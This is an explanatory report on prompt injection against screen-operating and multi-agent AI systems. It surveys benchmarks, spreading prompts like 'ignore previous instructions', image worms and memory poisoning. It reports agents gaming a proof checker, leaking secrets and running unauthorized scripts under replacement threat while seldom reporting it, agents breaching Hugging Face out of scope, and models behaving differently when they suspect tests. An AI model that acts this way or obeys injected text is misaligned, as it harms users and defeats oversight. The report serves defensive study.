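A screenshot merges everything on the display into one picture, with nothing to mark which parts are trustworthy. An email program shows its own menus next to a message from a stranger, and a shopping site shows its own prices next to reviews that anyone can post. An attacker can therefore put text on the agent's screen by posting a review, buying an advertisement or sending an email, without breaking into a website.

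The screenshot also includes details that a person would miss, such as tiny print or pale grey letters on white. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of researchers who hid instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts, in white or very small type, hoping for better scores. White text on a white page doesn't show up in a screenshot, but some browser agents also receive the page's HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page, and this contains the hidden text.

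The model then has to interpret a screenshot, which doesn't show which program drew which part. A web page can draw a box that looks exactly like an operating system warning. A suspicious person might try to drag the box outside the browser window, which is impossible if it belongs to the page. An agent could do the same, but only if something made it doubt the box.

The model usually acts by giving the coordinates of a point on the screen. If it misjudges the position by a few dozen pixels, it may press "Approve" when it meant "Reject". The screen can also change in the several seconds that may pass between the screenshot and the click, which lands on whatever then occupies that point. An advertisement that loads late may push the page down, or a notification may cover the button. An attacker who controls part of the page can also deliberately move a button there. Taking a second screenshot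 just before the click leaves less time for the screen to change, but does not eliminate the risk.

The next screenshot can mislead the model as well. A hostile notice that stays on the screen enters the history again at every step, which gives it several chances to work. A page can also show a false result. If it wrongly shows that a payment failed, the agent may pay twice.

### Protections that assume a person

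Browsers and operating systems ask for confirmation before risky actions because their designers assume that a person will read the question. When an agent controls the mouse, the model that chose the action also answers the question, and an attacker who suggested the action may influence the answer too.

Some of these protections depend on human reaction times. Some browsers disable the "Allow" button for about a second after a permission window appears, so that a person who was about to click on something else doesn't approve the request by accident. An agent that clicks five seconds after its last screenshot can press the button after the delay has ended, without having received an image of the window.

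A program can currently receive the same input whether an agent or its user clicks. *VPI-Bench* proposes that operating systems distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and apply stricter rules to the agent, such as extra verification before it deletes a file.

A browser also keeps websites apart through the same-origin policy, which normally prevents code from one site from reading another site's pages, even when the user has both open. A malicious page therefore can't look up the user's bank balance. But the policy restricts only the sites' code, so the user can still read the balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent operates the browser as the user does, so the policy doesn't restrict it either.

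Suppose the payments agent uses a browser logged in to the bank, the company's email and a supplier portal. An instruction in an email could lead it to open the bank's page, read the recent payments and send them to the attacker in a reply. The bank and the email provider would each receive ordinary requests from a logged-in customer. The agent is again a confused deputy, with the combined authority of every account in the browser. A separate browser profile logged in only to the bank would remove most of this authority.

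Information can also leave its original context without an attacker. For *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made 500 synthetic images of chats, forms, dashboards and other screens. Some contained personal data, such as a card number or a password, and others contained a harmful request. In April 2026 the researchers gave 100 of the images to four models: Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Depending on the test, the models could save a note about the image or email its contents to an operations inbox.

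They copied the personal data into the note or email in 78.8% of cases, and the harmful request in 85.5%. The reply to the user hardly ever contained the copied text, so someone who read only the reply would not have noticed. Some of this copying was to be expected, since notes are meant to preserve useful details. When the only tool was a web search, personal data ended up in the query in 1.0% of cases, but harmful requests did in 54.5%.

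A defensive instruction reduced the rate at which models copied personal data into notes and emails to 2.0%, but mostly because the models stopped using the tools, making no call in 94.2% of those cases. The same instruction reduced the copying of harmful requests only to 52.6%. Wang, Tang and colleagues measured only whether the models copied these requests, not whether they obeyed them.

### Tests with forged alerts and hostile pages

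In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on forged windows. They took records of ordinary tasks and, at one step in each, replaced the screenshot with one containing a false alert, such as a fatal system error with a reset button. An attack succeeded if the model named a point inside the attacker's button. Averaged over nine models, attacks succeeded in 63.69% of cases on desktop screens, 51.24% on phones and 43.00% on web pages. The researchers also tested documents and videos, where they judged success by what the model wrote.

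No software carried out the clicks, so these figures measure how often the model chose the wrong button, not how often harm followed. *AgentHijack* found a large gap between a model's output and the intended change to a computer. But counting only clicks that land on the attacker's button can also make a model look safer than it is. In one case, a forged window showed a request for access to a database. The model said it would click "AUTHORIZE" but gave coordinates outside the button, so the attack counted as a failure. A model that made the same decisions but clicked more accurately would have had a higher attack success rate. On desktop screens, Claude 4.5 Sonnet hit the attacker's button in 42.58% of cases, but the attack changed its intention or disrupted its task in 78.95%.

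*VPI-Bench* has 306 cases that trace an attack from the text on the screen to its consequences. It places the attacker's text in pop-ups, emails or chat messages on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. The text might tell the agent to upload a bank document or delete a file. Two Claude models controlled a whole computer, and six models worked only in a browser.

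*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, which sorts attacks on shopping agents by whom they harm. Its 264 cases combine 22 attack templates with 12 kinds of product. In 156 cases the attacker works through content such as reviews. In the rest, which serve as a comparison, the attacker alters the user's own request. The researchers ran every case three times on each of four agents, 3,168 runs in all.

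| Benchmark | Cases | Models | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VPI-Bench* | 306 | Two with full computer access, six in a browser | Agent completes the attacker's task | 0% to 51% with computer access, 17% to 100% in a browser |
| StakeBench | 264, of which 156 indirect | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two agents | Agent's action achieves the attacker's aim | 42% to 69% for indirect attacks |
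| *MMA-SafetyBench* | 1,083, of which 692 on web, desktop or phone screens | Nine | Model chooses a point inside the attacker's button | 14% to 85% on those screens |
| *VisualLeakBench* | 500 images, 100 of them used with agents | Four | Marked text appears in a note or email | 78.8% for personal data, 85.5% for harmful requests |

The rates aren't comparable across rows, because the benchmarks count different events. Many of the models are also old. For example, the two Claude models with full computer access in *VPI-Bench* were Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. The comparisons within each benchmark are more useful than the overall rates.

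Agents are more likely to follow an instruction that resembles their assigned task. In *VPI-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. In StakeBench, the two shopping agents bought the attacker's product in 70.83% and 79.17% of cases when it belonged to the category the user wanted, and in 30.56% and 27.78% when it belonged to another category. This puts the invoice system at greater risk, because a fraudster's request to change an account is much like the agent's normal work.

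Such attacks are also hard to notice. In StakeBench, attacks on the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19% of runs. A user who checked only that the shopping was complete would have missed many of these attacks.

Agents that navigate better may also encounter more attacks. When the StakeBench researchers started one agent directly at the hostile text, the attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs, compared with 70.8% when the agent had to start at the shop's homepage. Inspection of the runs suggested that the agent had sometimes failed before it reached the attack. If so, attacks will succeed more often against an agent that navigates more reliably but resists no better.

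The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. Of the two StakeBench agents, NanoBrowser has separate parts for planning and navigation, while BrowserUse has a single loop. Indirect attacks succeeded at nearly the same average rate against both, 55.13% for NanoBrowser and 53.42% for BrowserUse, so separating planning from navigation gave no clear protection. But replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 26.92 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by only 0.86 in BrowserUse, a difference that a test of the model alone would not have predicted.

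In *VPI-Bench*, Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task on the Amazon page in 31.7% of cases when run in Anthropic's computer-use software and in 100% of cases when run in a browser agent without Anthropic's protective layer. The researchers credit that layer with part of the difference, but the two agents received different test cases, so the comparison can't show how much the layer contributed.

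The evidence on protective instructions conflicts. Adding a warning to the system prompt had no consistent effect in *VPI-Bench*. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, an instruction to refuse malicious activity, with priority over later instructions, reduced the average attack success rate from 55.20% to 19.54% across all five kinds of task. Most of this reduction came from the protective instruction. Some of the original prompts had made attacks easier by telling agents to trust on-screen messages, but a neutral prompt without that advice reduced the rate only to 50.60%. The benchmarks used different models, instructions and measures of success, any of which could explain the disagreement.

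Most StakeBench attacks used text, but the researchers also ran a small test with product pictures. They added false promotional claims to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and changed nothing else on the page. The agent then chose that pack in 76.67% of cases, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent still chose it in 23.33% of cases. The picture contained false claims but no commands, so a filter that looks for instructions would have little to detect.

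### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants, who could revise an attack after each response, made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed a particular harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

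Eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use. The agents worked on simple imitations of booking systems, moderation dashboards and approval pages, with the attacker's text in a sidebar, an advertisement or a similar place. Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that called tools directly and 2.51% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were at opposite ends of the overall ranking, but attacks on both succeeded more often in computer use than in direct tool use (16.2% compared with 8.9% for Gemini, and 1.1% compared with 0.6% for Claude).

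Participants had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They could see the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

The published rates are also lower because they divide successes by all attempts, including those that nobody submitted for judging. Participants could look at a response before deciding whether to submit it. Across the competition, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. The concealment requirement lowered the rates further. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 performed the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, and in fewer than half of those did the reply also meet the required conditions.

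Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. But many successes reused an idea that had already worked. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, participants told the model that it was inside a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The tested models date from 2025, and attacks succeeded less often against at least one successor. When the researchers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, as well as a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agents.

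### Why a low rate can become a high one

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in Gray Swan's tests of the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts with the same 4.7% success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

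To allow for such differences, let pᵢ be the chance of success per attempt on task i, and average over m tasks:

P(n) = (1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose attacks on one task in ten succeed half the time and attacks on the other nine never do. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, and the attacker can never succeed on more than 10% of the tasks, however many attempts they make. If attacks on all ten tasks succeed 5% of the time, the single-attempt average is the same, but after 100 attempts per task the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on every one. Developers therefore need to publish results for repeated attempts as well as single ones.

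Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A low rate for a coding agent is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe when it operates a screen.

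Anthropic has also published attack success rates for Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. Its test program combined several known attack techniques, adapted them to the model's responses and made 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Sonnet 4, the rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%. The improved safeguards therefore lowered Sonnet 4's rate more than switching to Opus 4.5 would have.

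These figures are the share of attacks that succeed, so even a low rate can mean many successes across many attempts. If the 1.4% rate held outside the test, an attacker who sent hostile emails to 1,000 users' agents could expect about 14 successes, and wouldn't need to choose the victims in advance.

Attacks succeed less often against more recent models. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic had measured a 0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress, but the true rate may not be zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those that users face, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The scenarios were also Anthropic's own, and outsiders may think of attacks that its testers did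 not. In a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. In separate agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. These tests involved harmful requests from users, so a model can get better at resisting injected instructions while becoming easier for users to misuse.

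Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic had tested injection in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta offered a set of 97 agent tasks. These documents contain no common measure that a company could use to choose between browser agents.

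Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an injection test, a model might resist planted instructions partly because it suspects a test, then be less careful when a real supplier's invoice contains such instructions.

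## How one compromised agent reaches others through messages

In the invoice system, the payments agent receives only tasks from the orchestrator, so a fraudster who wants to move money has to get an instruction or a false claim through at least one other agent. The agents that relay it need not malfunction or run altered software. Here, an agent counts as compromised once an attacker's content steers what it sends to others.

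### What agents send each other

Most traffic between agents consists of requests, summaries, plans and files. The orchestrator might ask the document agent to read twelve invoices, receive a summary of each, and write a plan for paying them. If the payments agent needs to check a detail, it may open the original scan. Every agent that opens a file is exposed to any text hidden in it, while a summary includes only what the agent writing it kept. A false entry in a plan can affect many later steps, and a compromised agent can use a request to ask for an action directly.

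Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a message from one agent should remain a limited contribution to the next agent's work. They say failure begins when the receiving agent treats the message as trusted reasoning by default.

Models learn in training to give user requests more weight than tool output. When an orchestrator delegates a task to a sub-agent, the software commonly puts the orchestrator's message where a user's request would go, because the sub-agent has no other user. Text that the orchestrator read in a document can therefore reach the sub-agent as a user request and carry more weight than it should.

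Training agents to work together may also make it easier for a compromised agent to influence others. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to pursue goals together. The article raises the question of whether such models could be tricked into working against their users when they meet unfamiliar agents on the internet, but doesn't report a test of this.

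The receiving agent also has less to check a message against. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an agent that extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation. The next agent assumes the ID is valid and looks up the wrong person's account. The researchers used a generative model to help draw up their list of threats, and they did not measure how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would work just as well with an error planted by an attacker.

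Knowing who sent a message is not enough reason to act on it. In an example from *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), an agent preparing a document accepts help from a service that offers to check the supporting information. The service later calls itself the verification coordinator, declares the document checked and asks for immediate publication. Even if the service is who it claims to be, it may have no evidence that the document is correct and no authority to have it published, so the receiving agent would have to check identity, evidence and authority separately.

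### How an instruction loses its origin

Suppose a fraudster adds a line of small print to an invoice, telling the accounts staff to use a new bank account. The document agent's job includes reporting any change in a supplier's details, so it reports the new account without obeying the instruction itself.

| Stage | Content | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small print on the scan | Use account X for this and all later payments | Nothing yet |
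| Document agent's report | The supplier has moved to account X | A stranger's instruction has become a fact about the supplier |
| Orchestrator's task | Change the supplier's account to X, then pay | The fact has become an order from inside the company |

When the task reaches the payments agent, it contains no odd wording, no small print and no sign that the account number came from a scan, so a filter there would have nothing unusual to detect. A filter in front of the document agent would be more likely to catch the instruction, which is still in its original form at that point, but many honest invoices also announce changes of account.

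Yang and colleagues point out that an execution can be unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid on its own. Summarising or translating a message may remove information about its origin or purpose, and a later agent may need both to make a safe decision. Recording each message's sender doesn't restore that information. For example, the payments agent could verify that the task came from the orchestrator and still not know where the orchestrator got the number.

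Rewriting can also stop an attack. If the document agent passes on only text, a pattern of altered pixels in the scan does not reach the next agent, and a paraphrase may disable an instruction that depends on its exact wording. Attacks are most likely to survive rewriting when an honest agent would consider their content relevant, as with a new account number on an invoice.

A single agent doing the whole job could fall for the same fraud, but it would still have the scan in its history when it decided to pay, whereas the agent that makes that decision in the team does not have the scan.

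### Instructions that copy themselves

The false account number stops at the payments agent. An instruction can spread further only if it makes each agent that receives it include a working copy in its own output. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024, once with text and once with an image.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studies an attack that spreads between agents as text. The injected prompt instructs an agent to ignore its previous instructions, carry out part of the attacker's task and repeat the prompt in its reply. The next agent receives that reply as another agent's work and does the same. To steal data, the prompt also carries a record to which each agent adds what it knows. An agent that can run code then sends the record to the attacker, so no single agent needs both access to the secrets and a connection to the outside.

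Lee and Tiwari found that the attack spread even when agents did not share all of their messages. GPT-4o, the stronger of their two main models, was more dangerous than GPT-3.5 once compromised because it carried out the attacker's steps more reliably. A garbled copy is harmless, so this kind of attack works better when the model follows instructions precisely. Both models are now old, and their susceptibility is weak evidence about that of current models.

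*Agent Smith*, by Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), simulated up to a million agents, each running a multimodal model and keeping a small album of pictures. In each round, the simulation randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner sent a picture from its album with a question, and the answerer added the picture to its own album. The researchers optimised a single image so that agents would tend to choose it and would produce harmful output after receiving it. They placed this image in one agent's album and ran the simulation.

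Let c_t be the share of agents that carry the image at round t. The infection rate β is the probability that a carrier who asks a question passes the image to a clean partner. The recovery rate γ is the probability that a carrier loses the image during a round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. A carrier is a questioner half the time, and its partner is clean with probability 1 − c_t. The expected share in the next round is therefore

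c_{t+1} = (1 − γ)c_t + (β/2)c_t(1 − c_t).

At the start, almost every partner is clean, so 1 − c_t is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

c_{t+1} ≈ (1 + β/2 − γ)c_t.

The share grows if β/2 exceeds γ, which gives the threshold β > 2γ. At or below it, carriers lose the image at least as fast as they pass it on, and the spread dies out. Above it, the share rises until clean partners become scarce. Setting c_{t+1} equal to c_t gives the level at which it settles:

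c* = 1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, the number of carriers at first grows by 30% per round. If one agent in a million starts with the image, half of the agents carry it after about 54 rounds, and the share levels off at 75%. A population a thousand times larger would need only about 26 more rounds, because the growth is exponential.

A filter that blocked half of all transmissions would reduce β to 0.4. Growth would slow to 10% per round, but half of the agents would still end up with the image. The filter would have to block three-quarters of transmissions to reduce β to 0.2 and reach the threshold. Deleting the image faster would also work if it raised γ to 0.4 or more. Gu, Zheng and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that reaches the threshold.

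The equation describes averages over a large population. In a team of four, the only carrier may lose the image before passing it on, which would end the outbreak by chance even above the threshold. The equation also counts all carriers, though some may do no harm in a given round.

The simulation was also unlike a working product in other ways. It paired agents at random, which companies seldom do. In the invoice system, for example, the document agent has no reason to send a scan to the voice agent. The researchers could also inspect the model they attacked, and all the agents in a given simulation ran that same model. Tuned images transfer poorly between models, so a mixture of models would probably lower β. The result shows that an image can spread this way, but the speed depends on the setup the researchers chose.

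*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) moved the idea closer to a real application by testing it on email assistants that save incoming messages and consult them when drafting replies. When an assistant retrieved a hostile email from its saved messages, the model copied it into a reply along with private information. The recipient's assistant then saved that reply. The agents did not have to be paired artificially because people already email each other, but the experiments took place in a laboratory with assistants the researchers had built.

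More recent agents have also spread misconduct without any planted instruction. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports on a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and could use a message board, a shared library and private messages. Within an hour, some had found a way to trick the program that checked their proofs, and the trick spread through the library and by message. Unlike in *Prompt Infection*, the agents didn't have to copy a fixed text, because the trick was useful to any agent trying to get its proof accepted.

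Other agents used the same channels to resist by auditing the false proofs, warning their peers, staging boycotts and proposing fixes to the checker. The *Agent Smith* equation has no term for this resistance, since its clean agents only receive the image. A warning that travels as fast as the attack could both lower β and raise γ. But an attacker could also use false warnings to discredit honest agents, if others act on warnings without checking them.

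### Do agents trust peers more than outsiders?

The best-known figures on whether models give extra trust to other agents need careful reading. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) tested whether models could be made to install and run malware. The figures often quoted from its first version are 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for requests from a peer agent. In the peer test, according to *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, a poisoned retrieval agent passed a malicious command to another agent that had tools.

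These percentages are shares of the 17 models tested, with 7 vulnerable to direct injection and 14 to the peer's request. The 82.4% figure is not how often a peer's request works, since a model counts as vulnerable whether the attack succeeds on it easily or with difficulty. The paper found that some models refused a command given directly but carried out the same command for a peer, which is evidence that the sender can matter.

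A revised version of the paper weakens the contrast. Direct injection worked on 17 of the 18 models it covers (94.4%), and attacks from a peer agent worked on all 18, so the difference has shrunk from seven models to one. The revision supports the conclusion that another agent can deliver an attack to any of these models, but it leaves much less support for the claim that peers are twice as persuasive.

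AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, used an internal hackathon to test how coding agents respond to group pressure, as TechRadar reports in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. The agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token, a kind of password, secret. A forum with 24 other agents had the solution, but to join it an agent had to post the token and run a setup script. In 181 trials, agents revealed the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

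The comparison isolates the group's influence only if the ordinary forum made the same demands. If that forum only offered help, agents had little reason to reveal anything there, and part of the difference comes from the demands themselves. Which was the case is unclear from the news reports. The trials do show that an explicit instruction to keep a token secret was not enough to protect it.

Results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaking. If those 50 trials are among the 181, the remaining models revealed the token in about 21% of trials and ran the script in about 33%. The overall averages would then be too high for GPT-6.1-Sol and too low for the models that leaked most. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a secondhand summary, lists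 nine models and adds that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a full score.

When the researchers told agents that failure would lead to their replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. In 49 further runs that did not mention the forum, 80% of agents still opened it and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and five ran the script, according to HeadTopics.

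Agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 told the user unprompted, and all 43 acknowledged it when asked directly. For the script, 15 of 117 told the user unprompted and 109 acknowledged it when asked. These totals must come from a wider set of runs than the 181 trials, because 15% and 24% of those trials would be only about 27 tokens and 43 scripts. The lesson for a company is to ask each agent specific questions at the end of a task and check the answers against a log that the agent can't edit.

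An experiment at the security company Check Point complicates the idea that agents simply believe their peers. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes a finance agent that was told not to open a certain folder, although its report required a file in it. To follow the rule, the agent had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it received updates from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers wrote all the updates so they could change one thing at a time.

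Teammates' arguments for opening the restricted folder made the agent less likely to open it. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without these arguments, and in 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted and that several of them had already read the file. Appeals to cost and to a past favour also lowered the rate. But violations rose when the board showed teammates changing their minds, from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight.

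One possible explanation is that the agent recognised the arguments as attempts at persuasion but took the reversals as ordinary information about how others handled the problem. The experiment used a single model in a scenario tuned to leave it undecided, and an agent with a firmer initial tendency would probably be swayed less. Still, the pattern resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one message, an agent noted that the exploit was out of scope, then gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing.

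In more than 400 violations, the finance agent never cited a teammate as a reason. A reviewer who read only its explanations would have missed the teammates' influence. To detect it, the reviewer would need the messages the agent received before it acted and, ideally, a second run without those messages for comparison.

### Intercepted messages

Someone who controls the channel between agents can attack the system without first compromising any agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He et al., 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts the messages sent to one agent. The attacker uses a language model to write replacements that fit the conversation, and adjusts them according to how the victim responds. The victim then passes the effect on to the rest of the system in its own messages.

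In the invoice system, someone in this position could replace the account number in a task on its way to the payments agent. They could also read messages without changing them, hold back a warning until the payment had gone through, or resend an old payment request. In the classification that Yang and colleagues use, this is an infrastructure attacker, who controls a shared component such as the coordinator or the router. A member attacker controls one of the participating agents, and an external attacker controls only content or services outside the system.

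Message interception has well-known partial remedies. Encryption prevents outsiders on the network from reading messages. A digital signature lets the receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Numbering the messages reveals repeated or missing ones. None of this helps if the attacker controls the component that holds the keys, or if an uncompromised agent signs a summary that was already false.

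The newer difficulty is that agents often communicate in free text, so they can't reject a forged message for breaking a fixed format, as a program that expects a date and an amount can. The attacker can also add an explanation that makes a change sound routine.

If all the agents run inside one program, there may be no network connection to intercept, and an attacker who can alter their messages already controls the software. Interception matters more when agents belong to different companies or their messages pass through a service that neither side operates.

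### The shape of the network

How far a hostile message travels depends on which agents can contact each other. Suppose one of ten agents is compromised, a hostile message has a 50% chance of compromising its receiver, and each compromised agent sends it once to every agent it can contact. The expected number of further agents compromised is as follows.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Further agents compromised, on average |
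|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 1.0 |
| Star | An outer agent | 2.5 |
| Star | The central agent | 4.5 |
| Everyone connected to everyone | Any agent | 9.0 |

In a chain, a hostile message has to compromise each agent in turn to continue, so it usually stops early. In a fully connected network, an agent that resists the message from one sender soon receives it from others, and almost all agents are eventually compromised. In a star, the spread depends on the central agent. If that agent resisted 90% of hostile messages instead of 50%, an attack starting at an outer agent would compromise an average of 0.5 further agents instead of 2.5.

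The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real messages are not. If all ten agents run on the same model, a message that works on one will probably work on the rest. If the model resists the message, ten senders may have no more success than one. An honest agent may also correct a false claim instead of passing it on, and more connections then spread the correction too.

Experiments partly support this simple picture. *NetSafe* (Yu et al., 2024) introduced misinformation, bias and harmful content into networks of agents and found that highly connected networks were more susceptible. Performance in a star network fell by 29.7%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2024) compared a line, a flat group and a hierarchy of agents on tasks such as writing code and translating. The hierarchy lost the least performance when an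 agent was faulty.

One study found serious damage in a star, while the other found a hierarchy relatively safe, even though both have a central agent. The results don't contradict each other because the studies used different tasks and different kinds of fault. A central agent can protect the agents around it by noticing mistakes, or spread mistakes to all of them by repeating what it receives. The orchestrator in the invoice system could do either, depending on whether it compares each report with the original order.

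Yang and colleagues warn that changing the network usually changes other things too, such as what information and tools each agent can access. A fully connected team might do worse than a chain because its agents receive more hostile messages, or because more of them have access to the payment system. To attribute the result to the network's shape, a tester has to keep the tools, models and information the same. In open systems, agents can join or create new agents during a task, so the network at the end may differ from the one the tester examined at the start.

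### Contagious blocking

Some attackers only want a system to stop working. Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe one such attack, CORBA, in *Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems*. A message leads an agent to abandon its task, keep repeating the message and send it to the agents it can contact. Those agents do the same, so the blocked agents keep each other busy. Jing and colleagues say this pattern suppresses useful coordination as it spreads through the network.

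A safety filter would not normally recognise the message's request as harmful, because the message contains no malware or forbidden subject, and an uncompromised orchestrator might also instruct agents to repeat a step or forward a notice. A filter can look for repetition, but agents that check each other's work also repeat themselves often.

Such an attack also costs money. Suppose ten fully connected agents each send a 50-token message to the other nine in every round, and each agent's model processes its whole history every time. After T rounds, the models have processed

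10 × 9 × 50 × T(T + 1)/2

tokens of repeated messages. For 100 rounds, that is about 23 million tokens without any useful work. The cost grows with the square of the number of rounds because the old messages stay in every history. A limit on rounds or spending caps the bill, but the task remains unfinished when the limit takes effect.

An attacker can do this damage without reaching an agent that holds money or secrets. In the invoice system, blocking the orchestrator would be enough, since no other agent can assign a payment. Restarting the agents with empty histories would clear the blocking message, unless one of them had saved it to the shared memory.

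## Shared memory and inherited state

Restarting the agents does not erase what they have saved or what they have passed to agents they created. An attacker who gets content into either can wait for the system to use it.

### Where agents keep information

An agent system holds information in several places, which differ in who can change them and how long the contents last.

| Place | Who can write | Who reads | How long it lasts |
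|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | Developer, user, and anyone whose text the agent opens | The agent in that session | Until the session ends or the software drops old text |
| Long-term memory | Usually the agent, drawing on anything it has processed | The same agent in later sessions, sometimes for other users | Until someone deletes it or it expires |
| Shared document store | Staff and every agent with write access | Every agent with read access | Until someone deletes or replaces the document |
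| State copied to a new sub-agent | The parent agent or the software that creates the sub-agent | The sub-agent and any agents it creates | As long as the sub-agent runs, even if the parent's state changes |

These places can overlap. The supplier notes in the invoice system are long-term memory for the agent that writes them and a shared store for the other three. Several users can also share one memory store, and *SMSR* (2026) warns that a single user's interactions can then affect the responses that all later users receive.

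In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures that the agent follows when a similar task comes up. They consider procedures the higher-impact target because procedures directly control what the agent does.

### How a false memory takes hold

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and later retrieves. Suppose the document agent reads the invoice with the false account X in its small print. At the end of the session, it saves the note "Supplier takes payment to account X." Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives without an account number. The orchestrator looks up the supplier, retrieves the note and tells the payments agent to pay account X. By then, the malicious invoice is no longer in any agent's history, and the attacker has done nothing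 since sending it.

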